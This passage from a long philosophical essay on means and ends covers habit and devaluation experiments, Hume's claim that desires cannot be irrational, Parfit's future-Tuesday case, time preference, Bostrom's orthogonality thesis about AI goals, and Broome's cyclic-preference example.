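| Avoiding loud noises | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per cue | Experimenters removed one earpiece |
| Coins in a computer game | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per cue | Instructions stated that some coins now cost points |
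| M&Ms and Fritos | 64 | 1 or 3 days | Participants ate their fill of one snack |
| M&Ms and popcorn | 51 | 1 or 3 days | Participants ate their fill of one snack |

The two snack experiments followed Tricomi's procedure closely, but outside a scanner. In the first, the three-day group pressed an average of 8,642 times during training and the one-day group 1,897 times. Both groups then cut back on the snack they had filled up on, and the data were about four times as likely if the extra training had no effect on flexibility as if it had one. Only the noise experiment came close to showing an effect, and in that experiment the people with the most training adjusted as well as those with the least.

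de Wit and colleagues treat all five experiments as cases in which an outcome loses its value. This doesn't quite fit the shocks and noises, which were as unpleasant as ever. After the experimenters disconnected one wrist, pressing the pedal for that side was pointless because no shock could come, just as penicillin is pointless once an infection has cleared. So these two experiments show what people do when a means becomes useless. They mostly stop. Responses for the disconnected wrist fell by 74%, against 2% for the connected one. In the noise experiment, responses for the side without an earpiece fell by 79% and those for the other side didn't fall at all. The participants had been told about the change, and the test came straight afterwards.

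Two later attempts to repeat Tricomi's result also failed, one by Pool and colleagues at several sites and one by Gera and colleagues with participants in a scanner. Both teams noticed that most participants had barely adjusted to the change, however long they had trained, and concluded that one day of training was enough to form a habit. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suggest instead that many of these people still wanted the snack, since they didn't have to eat it on the spot and could save it for later. Others may have pressed because they thought a high score meant doing well, or because they were bored.

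To test this, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with money. They trained 107 students, 55 for one day and 52 for three, to earn pictures of gold bars and diamonds that were worth equal amounts. A message then announced a crisis in which gold would reduce their earnings. Longer training didn't make the students less responsive to the news. A statistical analysis sorted the students into 71 who adjusted strongly and 36 who adjusted less, though most of the 36 adjusted somewhat. The group that adjusted less included 24 of the 55 students with one day of training but only 12 of the 52 with three, the opposite of what we would expect if practice had made them rigid.

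The students who still rated gold as fairly pleasant also tended to adjust less, with a correlation of 0.32. The correlations in the snack data from Pool's and Gera's studies were weaker, at 0.20 and 0.28. All three are modest, and the researchers had not planned these analyses. But the results suggest that some of the apparent habits were ordinary means-end behaviour by people who still wanted the reward or had misunderstood the message.

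People have habits, but experimenters usually see them only when something stops people from thinking. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe tasks in which people respond out of habit when they have to answer very fast, but the same people respond correctly when they have more time. *The neural basis of habit formation measured in goal-directed response switching* (2026) measures habits by the extra effort needed to override them. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) describes a task that brings out inflexible responses within about an hour, although the researchers had to exclude roughly half of the participants in one experiment and 30% in another.

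*A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) provides the best evidence that training length matters. In its mobile game, people who trained for longer were less sensitive to a loss of value. But more engaged players, who practised more and won more, were more likely to remain goal-directed. Repetition may therefore produce habits mainly in people who aren't paying much attention.

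### Changed prizes and changed paths

The evidence so far might suggest that people either work out the value of an action afresh or repeat it blindly. Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, propose something in between, in which people store part of the calculation. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* (2024) describes an experiment of the kind that can detect this. Participants first learn two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a prize. We can give the pictures names:

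- red door, bridge, castle, then 10 points
- blue door, tunnel, garden, then 1 point

At this stage they should prefer the red door. They then see new sequences that begin at the bridge and the tunnel, so they don't go back through the doors. For some, the castle is now worth 1 point and the garden 10. For others, the castle is still worth 10 points and the garden 1, but the bridge now leads to the garden and the tunnel to the castle. Finally, everyone chooses between the two doors.

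In both cases the blue door is now the better choice. After the prizes change places, the red door still leads to the castle, but the castle is no longer worth reaching. After the paths change, the castle is as valuable as before, but the red door no longer works as a means of reaching it.

The neuroscientist Peter Dayan showed how to split a stored value into two parts, and *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (2017) gives the formula:

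V(start) = the sum over later states of M(start, later state) × R(later state)

R is the reward the person now expects in a state. M is how often they expect to visit that state from a given starting state, with later visits counting for less. If we ignore that discount, M from the red door is 1 for the castle and 0 for the garden, so the value of the red door is 1 × 10 + 0 × 1 = 10.

Suppose someone has stored these values of M. If they find that the castle is worth only 1 point and the garden 10, they update R, and the red door's value becomes 1 × 1 + 0 × 10 = 1. They switch to the blue door at once. If they instead find that the bridge leads to the garden, they update M for the bridge. But they haven't been through the red door again, so its M is still 1 for the castle and 0 for the garden. The formula still gives the red door a value of 10, and they wrongly choose it.

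| What the person stores | Choice after the prizes change | Choice after the paths change |
|---|---|---|
| Each single step, recombined when choosing | Blue | Blue |
| Where each door eventually leads | Blue | Red |
| Only the total value of each door | Red | Red |

In two studies, Momennejad and colleagues found that people adjusted better to changed rewards than to changed sequences, as the middle row predicts. They describe this as "a subtler, more cognitive notion of habit". The person stores a prediction about where an action leads, so they can still respond when they learn that the value of an outcome has changed.

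Adams and Dickinson's rats don't fit the bottom row either. As *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* (2026) explains, an agent that stores only total values should keep working for a spoiled reward until it experiences that reward. The rats slowed down without that experience, so they must have stored something about which food the lever produced. The experiment can't show whether they worked through single steps or relied on a stored prediction, because either would slow them down.

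People might also do worse when the paths change because they recombine single steps every time but learn more slowly about paths than about prizes. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (2026) tests a simulated planner of this kind, with a learning rate of 0.9 for prizes and 0.3 for paths, alongside agents that store predictions.

Whichever explanation is right, the people who chose the red door did not necessarily have a preference that conflicted with their beliefs. They knew that the red door leads to the bridge and had learned that the bridge leads to the garden, but some may never have put the two together. Similarly, the brother might read that a certain strain of bacteria resists penicillin, and a week later hear the name of the strain his sister has. If he doesn't connect the two, he still believes that penicillin will help, and his preference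 fits that belief. An experimenter could check by asking people, just before they choose, where the red door leads. Someone who answers "the garden" and then picks the red door hasn't updated their preference to fit their belief, while someone who answers "the castle" hasn't updated their belief to fit the evidence.

### Points, money and the sea

People can also lose track of an end while the means still works. Hsee, Yu and colleagues studied this in *Medium maximization*. They use "medium" for a token, such as points or money, that is worthless in itself but that people can exchange for something they want. In one experiment, they offered students a choice between working six minutes for a gallon of vanilla ice cream and working seven minutes for a gallon of pistachio. Other students faced the same choice with points added.

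Suppose a shorter job earns 60 points, which buy vanilla ice cream, and a longer job earns 100 points, which buy pistachio. Someone who prefers vanilla should still take the shorter job, because the points change neither the work nor the ice cream. But 100 looks better than 60, and adding points led more students to choose the longer job.

Hsee and colleagues attribute such effects to three illusions. A medium can make an option look better than it is, as in the ice cream experiment. It can make an uncertain option look certain, as when someone is sure to receive points but not sure what the points will buy. It can also make diminishing returns look constant. If each hour of work earns another 100 points, the tenth hour looks as rewarding as the first, even if the tenth 100 points buy something the worker hardly wants.

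Spiller and Ariely (2020) point out that people respond to the stated size of prices and wages even when real prices and wages stay the same. A worker may be pleased with a 5% raise in a year when all prices also rise 5%, though the raise buys nothing extra.

The philosopher John Stuart Mill thought that some people come to want money for itself. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), he writes that money is originally no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles", since its only worth is in what it buys. But he observes that many people want to possess money more than they want to use it, and that this desire can grow while their desires for the things it would buy fade. He thinks money has then become part of what they count as happiness.

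In 1937 the psychologist Gordon Allport named this process the "functional autonomy" of motives. In one of his examples, a man first goes to sea to earn a living. He later becomes a rich banker and no longer needs a sailor's wages, but he still longs for the sea. Allport argues that the longing began with the need to earn a living but no longer depends on it. The banker now values the sea for its own sake, just as the brother values his sister's survival.

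Mill's miser and Allport's sailor came to want a means for its own sake, but Hsee's students may not have. The students probably didn't care about points once the experiment was over. If an illusion led them to take the longer job, they should choose differently once they see through it. The sailor still wants to go to sea even though he knows he doesn't need the wages.

### Telling a stale value from a new terminal one

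Someone who keeps pursuing a means that no longer serves its old purpose may be making a mistake, saving effort, or pursuing something they now value for itself. Before choosing between these explanations, we should check that the means doesn't serve some other purpose. Some people who kept pressing for snacks may have wanted to eat them later. The miser may want security, and the sailor may miss his friends.

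If no other purpose is found, the next step is to remind the person of the facts and give them time to think. A stored value that no longer matches their beliefs should then stop influencing them, whereas the sailor's longing would remain. Stored values lose their influence in this way in the tasks where people respond out of habit under time pressure but correctly without it.

Reminding people can't show whether their behavior was a mistake or a sensible way to save effort, because either kind stops once they reflect. To tell the two apart, we have to compare the effort reflection takes with what it saves. Suppose a woman drives the same way to work every day. Stopping to recall whether she has heard anything relevant would take half a minute each morning. On one morning in a hundred, she has heard that the road is closed, and if she forgets this she loses 20 minutes. Driving without thinking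 therefore loses her an average of 0.2 minutes a day, which is less than the half minute she would spend on recall. When she drives into a closure she had heard about, she makes a mistake, but it comes from a policy that saves her time overall.

If roadworks begin and closures affect one morning in ten, the average loss rises to two minutes a day, and she should start to think before she sets off. Whether she relies on a habit to save effort should depend on the stakes and on how often things change. If she carries on as before through months of roadworks, the habit no longer saves her anything overall.

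The snack and money experiments differed in their stakes. People lost almost nothing by pressing for an unwanted snack, and many kept doing it, whereas the students lost money by pressing for gold after the crisis, and most of them cut back sharply. We would expect this difference if people revise a stored value only when it matters, but it also fits Vázquez-Millán and colleagues' own explanation that the snacks were never really unwanted. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by charging people a small fee for each press, keeping the snacks the same, and asking them separately whether they wanted any more to eat.

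Finding new ways to get a thing is better evidence that a means has become terminal than a willingness to pay for it, which isn't enough because people can also pay out of habit. A habit connects a particular cue with a particular response, so a rat that presses a lever out of habit has no reason to do anything else in order to press it. Someone who wants a thing for itself will learn unfamiliar ways to get it, as the sailor does when he charters a boat. We could test an overtrained rat by hiding the lever behind a door that opens only when the rat pulls a chain. If the rat has come to value pressing for its own sake, it should learn to pull the chain even though the lever delivers nothing.

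If we announced that banknotes would be worthless next month, a person who wants money for what it buys would spend it now, while a miser might keep it. But if the miser lost interest in the notes, that wouldn't prove he had wanted them only as a means. He may have valued them for themselves, but only as long as they were useful, like the owner of the enamelled frying pan.

The explanation can also change over time while the behaviour stays the same. Suppose a baker wakes at four in the first week of her retirement and is half dressed for work before she remembers. She is acting out of habit. If a year later she sets an alarm for four so she won't miss the empty streets, she has come to want the early morning for itself.

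## Whether a terminal value can be irrational

Once the retired baker wants the early mornings for their own sake, no fact about her old job can show that she is mistaken. Hume's followers think nothing else can either, and they say the same about far worse desires. Hume's own argument for this view is short, but an instrumentalist who agrees with the conclusion will find its premises hard to accept.

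### Hume's argument

Hume first argues that reason alone cannot move anyone to act. A merchant, for example, adds up what he owes somebody only because he wants to pay his debts and go to market. Learning that one thing causes another cannot matter to people who are indifferent to both. Hume then argues that reason cannot oppose a passion, his word for desires and emotions generally, because only an impulse can resist an impulse, and reason doesn't supply any. He concludes that reason is, and ought only to be, "the slave of the passions".

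At most, this shows where the push to act comes from. A passion might still be mistaken in some way. To rule that out, Hume adds an argument about truth:

1. Something can be contrary to reason only by being contrary to truth.
2. Only a representation can be contrary to truth, because falsehood is a mismatch between a copy and the thing it copies.
3. A passion doesn't represent anything.
4. So a passion cannot be contrary to reason.
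5. A passion may come with a false judgment, and then people call the passion unreasonable, but the fault lies in the judgment.

To support the claim that passions don't represent anything, Hume says that his anger no more refers to something else than does his being thirsty, sick, or more than five feet tall.

He then concludes that it would not be against reason for him to prefer the end of the whole world to a scratch on his finger, or to choose his own total ruin to spare a stranger the slightest uneasiness. He isn't recommending either preference, and people can still call the first one monstrous without calling it irrational.

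Hume's next claim, which is quoted less often, is that it is "as little contrary to reason" to prefer what he acknowledges to be his lesser good to his greater. He thus denies that reason requires even prudence, a requirement many people accept while doubting that reason requires kindness to others. He says a trivial good can, in certain circumstances, arouse a stronger desire than a great one, just as a well-placed one-pound weight can lift a hundred pounds.

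Hume also explains why this sounds wrong. Some passions, such as benevolence and the love of life, are so calm that people hardly feel them and mistake them for reason. If someone says that reason led them to spare the world and accept the scratch, Hume would reply that their motive was benevolence.

### Whether desires represent nothing

The comparison with being five feet tall looks wrong, because height isn't about anything, whereas the brother's wish is *that his sister live*. Hume himself gives passions objects. In *Of the Passions*, the second book of the *Treatise*, he writes that the object of pride is always the self. When a man is vain about his beautiful house, the object of his pride is himself, and the house is its cause.

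He can make the two passages consistent. In his account, the idea of the house produces pride, a pleasant feeling that then turns the man's thoughts to himself. The ideas of the house and of himself represent things, while the feeling only has causes and effects. This account is harder to extend to desires. A feeling that merely makes the brother think of his sister could equally be a wish that she die, so it is hard to explain why only her survival would satisfy his wish.

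A follower of Hume could concede that desires represent things but deny that they aim to be accurate. *Instrumentalism* (Fehige 2001) retells a comparison that goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe. A shopper carries a list of things to buy, and a detective following him lists what he puts in his basket. If both lists include butter but the basket holds margarine instead, the shopper should change what is in the basket, while the detective should change her list. Desires are like the shopper's list and beliefs are like the detective's, a difference philosophers call "direction of fit". On this view, an unfulfilled desire is not false, just as a shopping list is not false when the basket doesn't match it.

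Fehige is an instrumentalist, but he doesn't think this comparison can support a theory of rationality. It defines a desire as a state that the world "should" match. If "should" means only that people tend to make the world match their desires, it is unclear why that tendency should give anyone a reason. If "should" means that it is rational to make the world match them, the definition already assumes an account of what is rational.

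Even if desires cannot be false, Hume still needs the premise that only falsehood is contrary to reason, and a true belief can be unreasonable. A man who is certain that his lottery ticket will win, because he dreamed of the number, is unreasonable even if the ticket wins. In a similar case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, someone with claustrophobia may be terrified in a small room while knowing that there is no danger. The fear seems irrational, although no false judgment accompanies it.

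The premise causes particular trouble for instrumentalists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example of Broome's in which a man in a burning hotel intends to live and knows that he must escape through the open window. He sits on the windowsill, singing happily, until the flames kill him. He has no false beliefs, so Hume has no more grounds to criticise him than to criticise the brother who still wants to give useless penicillin. But instrumentalists would consider him plainly irrational. Several philosophers, including Korsgaard, therefore read Hume as a sceptic about all practical reason, though Kieran Setiya disagrees.

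However we interpret Hume, his argument cannot exempt ends from rational criticism without also exempting the choice of means. If the man on the windowsill can be irrational without believing anything false, perhaps someone with a terrible ultimate desire can be too. Instrumentalists need another reason to criticize the choice of means but not ends.

### Fehige's instrumentalism

Fehige tries to provide one by asking what an end is. In his account, something is dear to a person if she would be pleased to represent it to herself fully and vividly, or at least more pleased than if she represented its opposite. A plumber who is thinking about a dripping tap still cares about his children, because he would be pleased if he thought about their happiness. The account excludes pleasure caused by a drug and pleasure in something merely because it is a means. A child who would feel no joy at the thought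 of a new bicycle doesn't desire one, even if she behaves in ways that would get her one.

He then argues from welfare, or how well a person's life goes for her, to a desire-based view of rationality:

1. Nothing is good for a person unless it connects with her mind in some way. Sunshine does nothing for someone who is indifferent to it and to everything it brings.
2. Pleasure connects with her mind, and so does getting what she wants.
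3. Everyone wants pleasure, so pleasure is one case of getting what one wants. Welfare is therefore the fulfilment of desires.
4. It is rational for a person to do what she believes is best for her.
5. So it is rational for her to do what she believes will best fulfil her desires.

Fehige thinks pleasure alone would not be enough. Suppose a writer spends her last months in agony finishing a book that she wants people to read, and someone throws the typescript away as soon as she dies. She never feels the loss, but Fehige believes she has suffered one. To show that everyone wants pleasure, he argues that nobody can fully imagine a pleasant state without being in it. Fully imagining the state is therefore pleasant, so by his definition the person desires that state.

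The argument is weakest where it links welfare to rationality. Parfit imagines choosing a painful death to save several other people, when he could have lived on happily without remorse. Most people would say that this choice is worse for him but perfectly rational. Fehige has to say that it is better for him, because it is what he most wants. But if "best for her" includes whatever a person wants for strangers, the premise that it is rational to do what is best for oneself no longer expresses the familiar thought that it is stupid to harm oneself, and it comes close to assuming the conclusion.

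Fehige also appeals to tolerance. He says it would be presumptuous to approve of collecting stamps but not coins, and he extends the same tolerance to people who want to count blades of grass or own a saucer of mud. If someone really wants one of these things, and getting it wouldn't frustrate her other desires, he thinks she should go ahead. But opponents of instrumentalism can be tolerant too, because they can believe that a great many ends are worth pursuing even if a few are not. Parfit thinks that nobody is irrational for loving or hating cold showers, and he calls Thomas Nagel's imagined desire for parsley on the moon an excellent whim.

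A critic might add that Fehige has only moved the rational criticism of ends into his definition of an end. Suppose a man longs for fame but would be repelled if he vividly pictured strangers following him home. The critic would say that clear thinking shows his end to be irrational. Fehige would reply that fame was never the man's end, because it is unclear in what sense he wanted something he would stop wanting as soon as he grasped what it was. This is a reasonable way to use the word "end", but it makes the claim that ends cannot be irrational partly a matter of definition.

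### What expected utility theory leaves open

Decision theory can seem to support instrumentalism because it doesn't classify any utility function as irrational. It derives utilities from the agent's own preferences. If an agent's preferences among gambles obey certain axioms, we can assign each outcome a number, its utility, so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The axioms concern how preferences fit together and don't mention any particular outcome.

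A man who would rather see the world destroyed than scratch his finger can easily satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. Suppose his utilities are 1 if neither happens, 0.9 if the world is destroyed and 0 if he scratches his finger. He is then indifferent between the certain destruction of the world and a 10% risk of a scratch, since 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. He would accept a 5% risk of a scratch to save everyone, but not a 15% risk.

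This shows only that he passes every test in the theory. Probability theory is just as permissive about beliefs. Someone can assign a probability of 0.99 to the claim that the moon is made of cheese and still obey every rule of probability, as long as their other probabilities are consistent with it. We still criticize that belief, because we hold beliefs to other standards besides coherence.

A follower of Hume will reply that nothing constrains desires the way evidence constrains beliefs. That may be true, but it is what the two sides disagree about, and the axioms of expected utility theory don't help settle it.

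### Indifference to future Tuesdays

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit devised a case to show that a desire can be irrational even if it involves no false belief. A man cares equally about every part of his future, except that he never cares about pain or pleasure on a future Tuesday. When Tuesday arrives, he minds pain as much as anyone. But when he plans ahead, he always prefers great suffering on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day. Bostrom (2012) quotes the case in *The Superintelligent Will*.

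Parfit rules out the obvious excuses. The man knows that an operation on Tuesday would hurt much more, that he himself would feel it, and that Tuesday is just a name in a conventional calendar. The argument is then simple:

1. If reason cannot fault a desire that involves no false belief, it cannot fault this man's indifference.
2. His indifference is irrational, because the fact that agony will come on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it to mild pain.
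3. So reason can fault some desires that involve no false belief.

Hume's followers have to deny that the man is irrational. Parfit expects them to object that the case is too bizarre to judge, so he compares it with more familiar attitudes. Many people care more about their own community than about strangers, and few would call this irrational. Parfit contrasts them with someone who gives generously to victims of a fire within a mile of his home but cares little about victims a quarter of a mile further out. Parfit thinks drawing such an arbitrary line is irrational in the same way as not caring what happens to you on future Tuesdays.

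However, the man has a problem that an instrumentalist can recognise. Suppose he has an appointment for a mildly painful operation on Wednesday. On Monday he would pay $10 to have an agonising one on Tuesday instead. Once the operation starts on Tuesday, he would pay far more to stop it and wait for Wednesday. If the clinic accepts both payments, he ends up with his original appointment, having lost money and suffered agony for nothing. We can see that something has gone wrong without deciding whether pain on Tuesdays is objectively bad.

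Richard Chappell's blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) reports the philosopher Sharon Street's attempt to remove this conflict. She agrees that the man's earlier and later selves are effectively in conflict if his concerns change at midnight, so she describes a more coherent man, Indy, who is indifferent to pain on Tuesdays even while he feels it. He gets through the day as calmly as a Buddhist monk who distances himself from the pain of hot coals. When we imagine him in detail, she argues, he seems very strange but not obviously irrational.

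Chappell objects that Indy doesn't suffer on Tuesdays. If he were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell it was Tuesday because his pain had stopped bothering him. His preference may therefore depend, as most people's do, on how bad the pain is for him rather than on the day itself.

To separate the two, Chappell offers Indy a choice between two sessions in a machine that controls his experiences. One would give him intense suffering on Tuesday while making him believe it was Wednesday, so that he couldn't detach himself. The other would give him moderate suffering on Wednesday. If he chooses the Wednesday session, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all. If he chooses the Tuesday session, Chappell thinks he is as irrational as Parfit's original man.

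Chappell shows that Indy seemed reasonable only because he wasn't suffering. But like Parfit, Chappell relies on how choosing the Tuesday session strikes us, and gives no new argument that it is irrational. Someone on Street's side could agree that Indy would be doing himself terrible harm and that his friends should stop him, and say that this explains our horror. Inside the machine Indy would want the suffering to end, but only because he falsely believed that it was Wednesday.

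An instrumentalist could use Fehige's account to criticise Parfit's man for neglecting one of his own desires. If fully imagining pleasure is pleasant, then fully imagining agony should be agonising. By Fehige's definition, the man therefore desires to avoid agony on Tuesday, even though this desire doesn't affect his plans on Monday. The criticism wouldn't apply to Indy, because if he fully imagined his pain on Tuesday, he would imagine not minding it.

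### Preferring things because they come sooner

A much more common attitude is to care less about pains and pleasures the further in the future they are. Economists call this pure time preference when the delay itself is the reason. Someone who takes money now because they may be dead next year, or because they could invest it, wants it sooner for a different reason.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls held that it is irrational to have a pure time preference, which means caring more or less about something merely because it comes earlier or later. In his view, a rational person has an impartial concern for every part of their life.

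Parfit is less sure, and thinks it may be defensible to care less about something because it is distant in time. He takes seriously a challenge from the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who argued that if an egoist may ask why he should sacrifice his own happiness for someone else's, he may also ask why he should sacrifice a present pleasure for a greater one in the future. People who think it rational to favour themselves over others therefore need to explain why it isn't equally rational to favour their present selves over their future selves.

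Parfit also argues that people have reason to care about their future partly because of psychological connectedness. This connectedness consists of direct links, such as memories and character traits, between a person at one time and the same person at another. These links nearly always weaken over longer periods, so he concludes that a person can rationally care less about their more distant future.

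Parfit's argument does not defend pure time preference, because its ground for caring less about a future time is weaker connectedness, not distance. Suppose an illness will take away most of a woman's memories next year, and treatment will restore them the year after. She is less connected to herself as she will be next year than as she will be the year after, so by Parfit's argument she could rationally care less about the nearer year. Rawls could accept this and still deny that time matters in itself.

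Only some patterns of pure time preference lead to inconsistent choices, and an instrumentalist could object to those patterns on that ground. Parfit imagines a man who gives full weight to any pain in the next 12 months and half weight to any later pain. He prefers three weeks of pain in 13 months to two weeks of pain in 11 months, because the three weeks count as only 1.5. Six weeks later, both ordeals fall within the next 12 months and get full weight, so he wishes he had chosen the two weeks, although he has learned nothing new.

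A man who halves the weight of a pain for every month of delay never has this problem. The two-month gap between the ordeals always divides the weight of the later one by four, so he prefers the later one today and keeps preferring it until the earlier one would have begun. But he would also accept a pain about 4,000 times as bad in a year's time to avoid one today, because twelve halvings divide its weight by 4,096. His choices are more consistent than those of the man with the 12-month line, but they could do him far more harm.

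### Reasons from desires and reasons from value

According to desire-based theories, what people have reason to do depends on what would get them the things they now most want for their own sake, while on value-based theories it depends on what is worth achieving, whether or not they want it. The table compares these theories with Hume's view, using cases in which the person has no false beliefs.

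| The person's choice | Hume | Desire-based theory | Value-based theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroys the world to avoid a scratch, and wants nothing more than to avoid it | Not contrary to reason | Has reason to do it | Has no good reason to do it |
| Accepts total ruin to spare a stranger slight uneasiness, but most wants a good life | Not contrary to reason | Acts against their reasons | Acts against their reasons |
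| Chooses agony on Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday, in line with their strongest present desires | Not contrary to reason | Has reason to do it | Has reason not to do it |
| Collects stamps and leaves coins to others, because they enjoy stamps more | Not contrary to reason | Has reason to do it | Has reason to do it |

James Dreier adapts a story by Lewis Carroll to argue that instrumental rationality has a special status. In the story, a tortoise accepts the premises of a valid argument but won't draw the conclusion. Adding the premise "if these premises are true, the conclusion is true" doesn't help, because he won't use that one either. Likewise, if someone never takes the means to their ends, giving them the further end of being instrumentally rational won't help. Dreier infers that nobody could respond to reasons at all without instrumental rationality, and that all ultimate reasons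 are instrumental.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that even if people need instrumental rationality to have reasons, this doesn't determine what they have reason to do. We can make the same point about belief. A person who never drew conclusions could hardly reason about evidence, but it doesn't follow that only the rules of logic can support a belief.

The encyclopedia also points out that a principle for passing reasons from ends to means cannot create reasons by itself, so if it were the only truth about reasons, there would be none to pass on. (Korsgaard's argument that reason must require some ends starts from a similar thought.) Desire-based theories therefore also need the claim that people have reason to satisfy their desires. This is a claim about which ends matter, and its defenders have to argue for it, just as their opponents have to argue that avoiding agony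 matters.

Desire-based theories face an objection whether or not they count past and future desires. If only present desires count, Parfit's man has no reason on Monday to avoid agony on Tuesday, which many people find unbelievable. Fehige assumes, as a simplification, that past and future desires count too. The man's desire on Tuesday to be free of pain would then give him a reason on Monday. But on Monday he doesn't care what he will want on Tuesday, so none of his present desires supports that reason. Accepting it means giving up part of what made desire-based theories attractive.

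Value-based theories handle the case easily, but their defenders have to say what makes some ends worth pursuing and how anyone can know which ends those are. The claim that agony is bad is about as secure an example as they could find. A complete list of worthwhile ends is much harder to defend, and someone can accept the judgment about agony without accepting the rest of the list.

### Intelligence and final goals

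Bostrom discusses Parfit's man to distinguish being irrational from being unintelligent. His *orthogonality thesis* is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, which is his term for a terminal value. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means and ends. He thinks an extremely intelligent AI could have no final goal except to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines.

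The simple decision-maker from the penicillin case shows why this is plausible. It assigned a utility of 1 to the sister's survival and 0 to her death. If we swap the two numbers, the same calculation favors withholding the drug, because her probability of dying is 0.7 without the drug and 0.1 with it. The probabilities are just as accurate, and the calculation is no harder.

Bostrom allows some exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complex goal, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. These exceptions don't affect the thesis's most striking claim, that great intelligence doesn't rule out a goal people would find pointless or horrifying.

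The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, whereas Hume's claim is about which desires reason can fault. Either could be true without the other. Parfit could agree that a brilliant agent whose ultimate goal is to count grains of sand is possible and still call it irrational. Someone who agreed with Hume that no ultimate desire is contrary to reason could still believe that, psychologically, all highly intelligent minds come to care about others. Bostrom doesn't take a position on whether indifference to future Tuesdays is irrational. His argument requires only that a man with this indifference could be excellent at planning.

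Hume's idea that beliefs alone never motivate anyone does support the thesis. If this is true, a mind could learn everything about what is good without acquiring any new goals. But Bostrom doesn't rely on this. Even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or might be very intelligent without ever forming those beliefs. It might also work so differently from a human mind that nothing in it clearly corresponded to a belief or a desire.

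*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses Parfit's man to question the thesis but allows that it may be correct. The best argument of this kind is that some ends are irrational, and that a mind far better at reasoning than ours would discover this and give those ends up. Bostrom answers that an agent could be perfect at means-end reasoning and still lack whatever ability reveals which ends are worth having.

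The answer works because he defines intelligence narrowly. An opponent could reply that abilities can't be separated so neatly. A mind that can discover truths in physics, mathematics and psychology is good at discovering truths in general, so if there are truths about which ends are worth pursuing, it should discover those too. This is a fair reason to doubt that such a mind would stay ignorant of those truths, but it doesn't show that the mind would change its goals. A torturer may understand better than most people how bad pain is, and use that knowledge to choose his methods. To refute the thesis, the opponent would have to show that understanding the worth of an end makes almost any possible mind care about it, and cases like the torturer's suggest that this isn't true even of humans.

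The orthogonality thesis also leaves open which combinations of intelligence and goals are likely. The way people build artificial minds might make some goals common and others rare. Bostrom says it would be easier to create an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, than one with human-like values, but the thesis could be true even if this engineering claim were wrong.

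## How the description of outcomes decides what counts as terminal

If reason can fault people's means but never their ends, anyone accused of choosing a useless means can easily defend the choice by saying that it was an end. A man who gives his sister penicillin, knowing that it can't help her, has chosen badly if he values only her survival, but not if he also values giving the drug for its own sake by enough to outweigh the disutility of the treatment.

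Offering him more choices would not settle which description is right. If he still gives the drug when its disutility is 0.10, we can say giving it must be worth at least that much to him. If he gives it on weekdays but not at weekends, we can say he values giving it on weekdays. However strange his choices are, some set of terminal values would make them correct.

The same difficulty affects ordinary choices. Border (2020), in *Preference and Rational Choice*, imagines having a burrito for lunch on Monday, pasta on Tuesday and sushi on Wednesday. We could count these as three choices from one menu and infer something about how much he likes each dish. But if we count them as a single choice of "burrito on Monday, pasta on Tuesday and sushi on Wednesday", we can infer almost nothing.

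Whether there is a right description depends on what preferences are. Behaviourists hold that talk of preferences only redescribes what people do, so if two descriptions fit everything the brother does, neither is truer. Mentalists hold that preferences are real states of mind. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend the mentalist view and compare preferences to electrons, which scientists accept as real although they can't observe them. If mentalists are right, the brother either values giving the drug for its own sake or he doesn't, and his choices are only part of the evidence.

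### Maurice's holidays

Broome's *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) uses redescription to argue against Humeans, who in Broome's sense believe that no preference is irrational on its own. Extreme Humeans believe only this, while moderate Humeans also believe that some combinations of preferences are irrational, and recognise two kinds of constraint on such combinations.

One constraint links means to ends. If you prefer A's result to B's and have no intrinsic preference between A and B themselves, it is irrational to prefer B to A. The brother can escape this constraint by saying that he has an intrinsic preference for giving penicillin.

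The other constraint is consistency, and its best-known form is transitivity: if you prefer A to B and B to C, it is irrational to prefer C to A. This looks harder to escape, because it applies whatever people care about. Broome's example of a man called Maurice suggests that it isn't. Maurice has three preferences about his holiday:

- he prefers Rome to mountaineering
- he prefers staying at home to Rome
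- he prefers mountaineering to staying at home

These preferences form a circle. If Maurice could choose among all three holidays, he would prefer one of the others to whichever he picked.

The most famous argument against such cycles is the money pump. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a stamp collector who pays 10 cents for each swap. We can do the same to Maurice if each swap he prefers is worth at least $10 to him. He starts with a booking for Rome.

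| The agent's offer | What Maurice has afterwards | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home instead of going to Rome | Home | $10 |
| Go mountaineering instead of staying at home | Mountaineering | $20 |
| Go to Rome instead of mountaineering | Rome | $30 |

Maurice has his original booking back and is $30 poorer, and the agent can start again. According to the encyclopedia, the argument assumes that Maurice can trade money against holidays and that, however much he has already paid, the next swap is always worth some sum to him. He could also save his money by refusing the first swap, if he saw the others coming. The pump is therefore better at showing that his preferences conflict than at predicting that he will go bankrupt.

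Maurice has a defence. As Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, tells the story, he thinks that staying at home would make him look like a coward if he had turned down mountaineering, but not if he had turned down Rome. He therefore counts these as two different outcomes, and ranks four things instead of three:

1. staying at home after turning down Rome
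2. going to Rome
3. mountaineering
4. staying at home after turning down mountaineering

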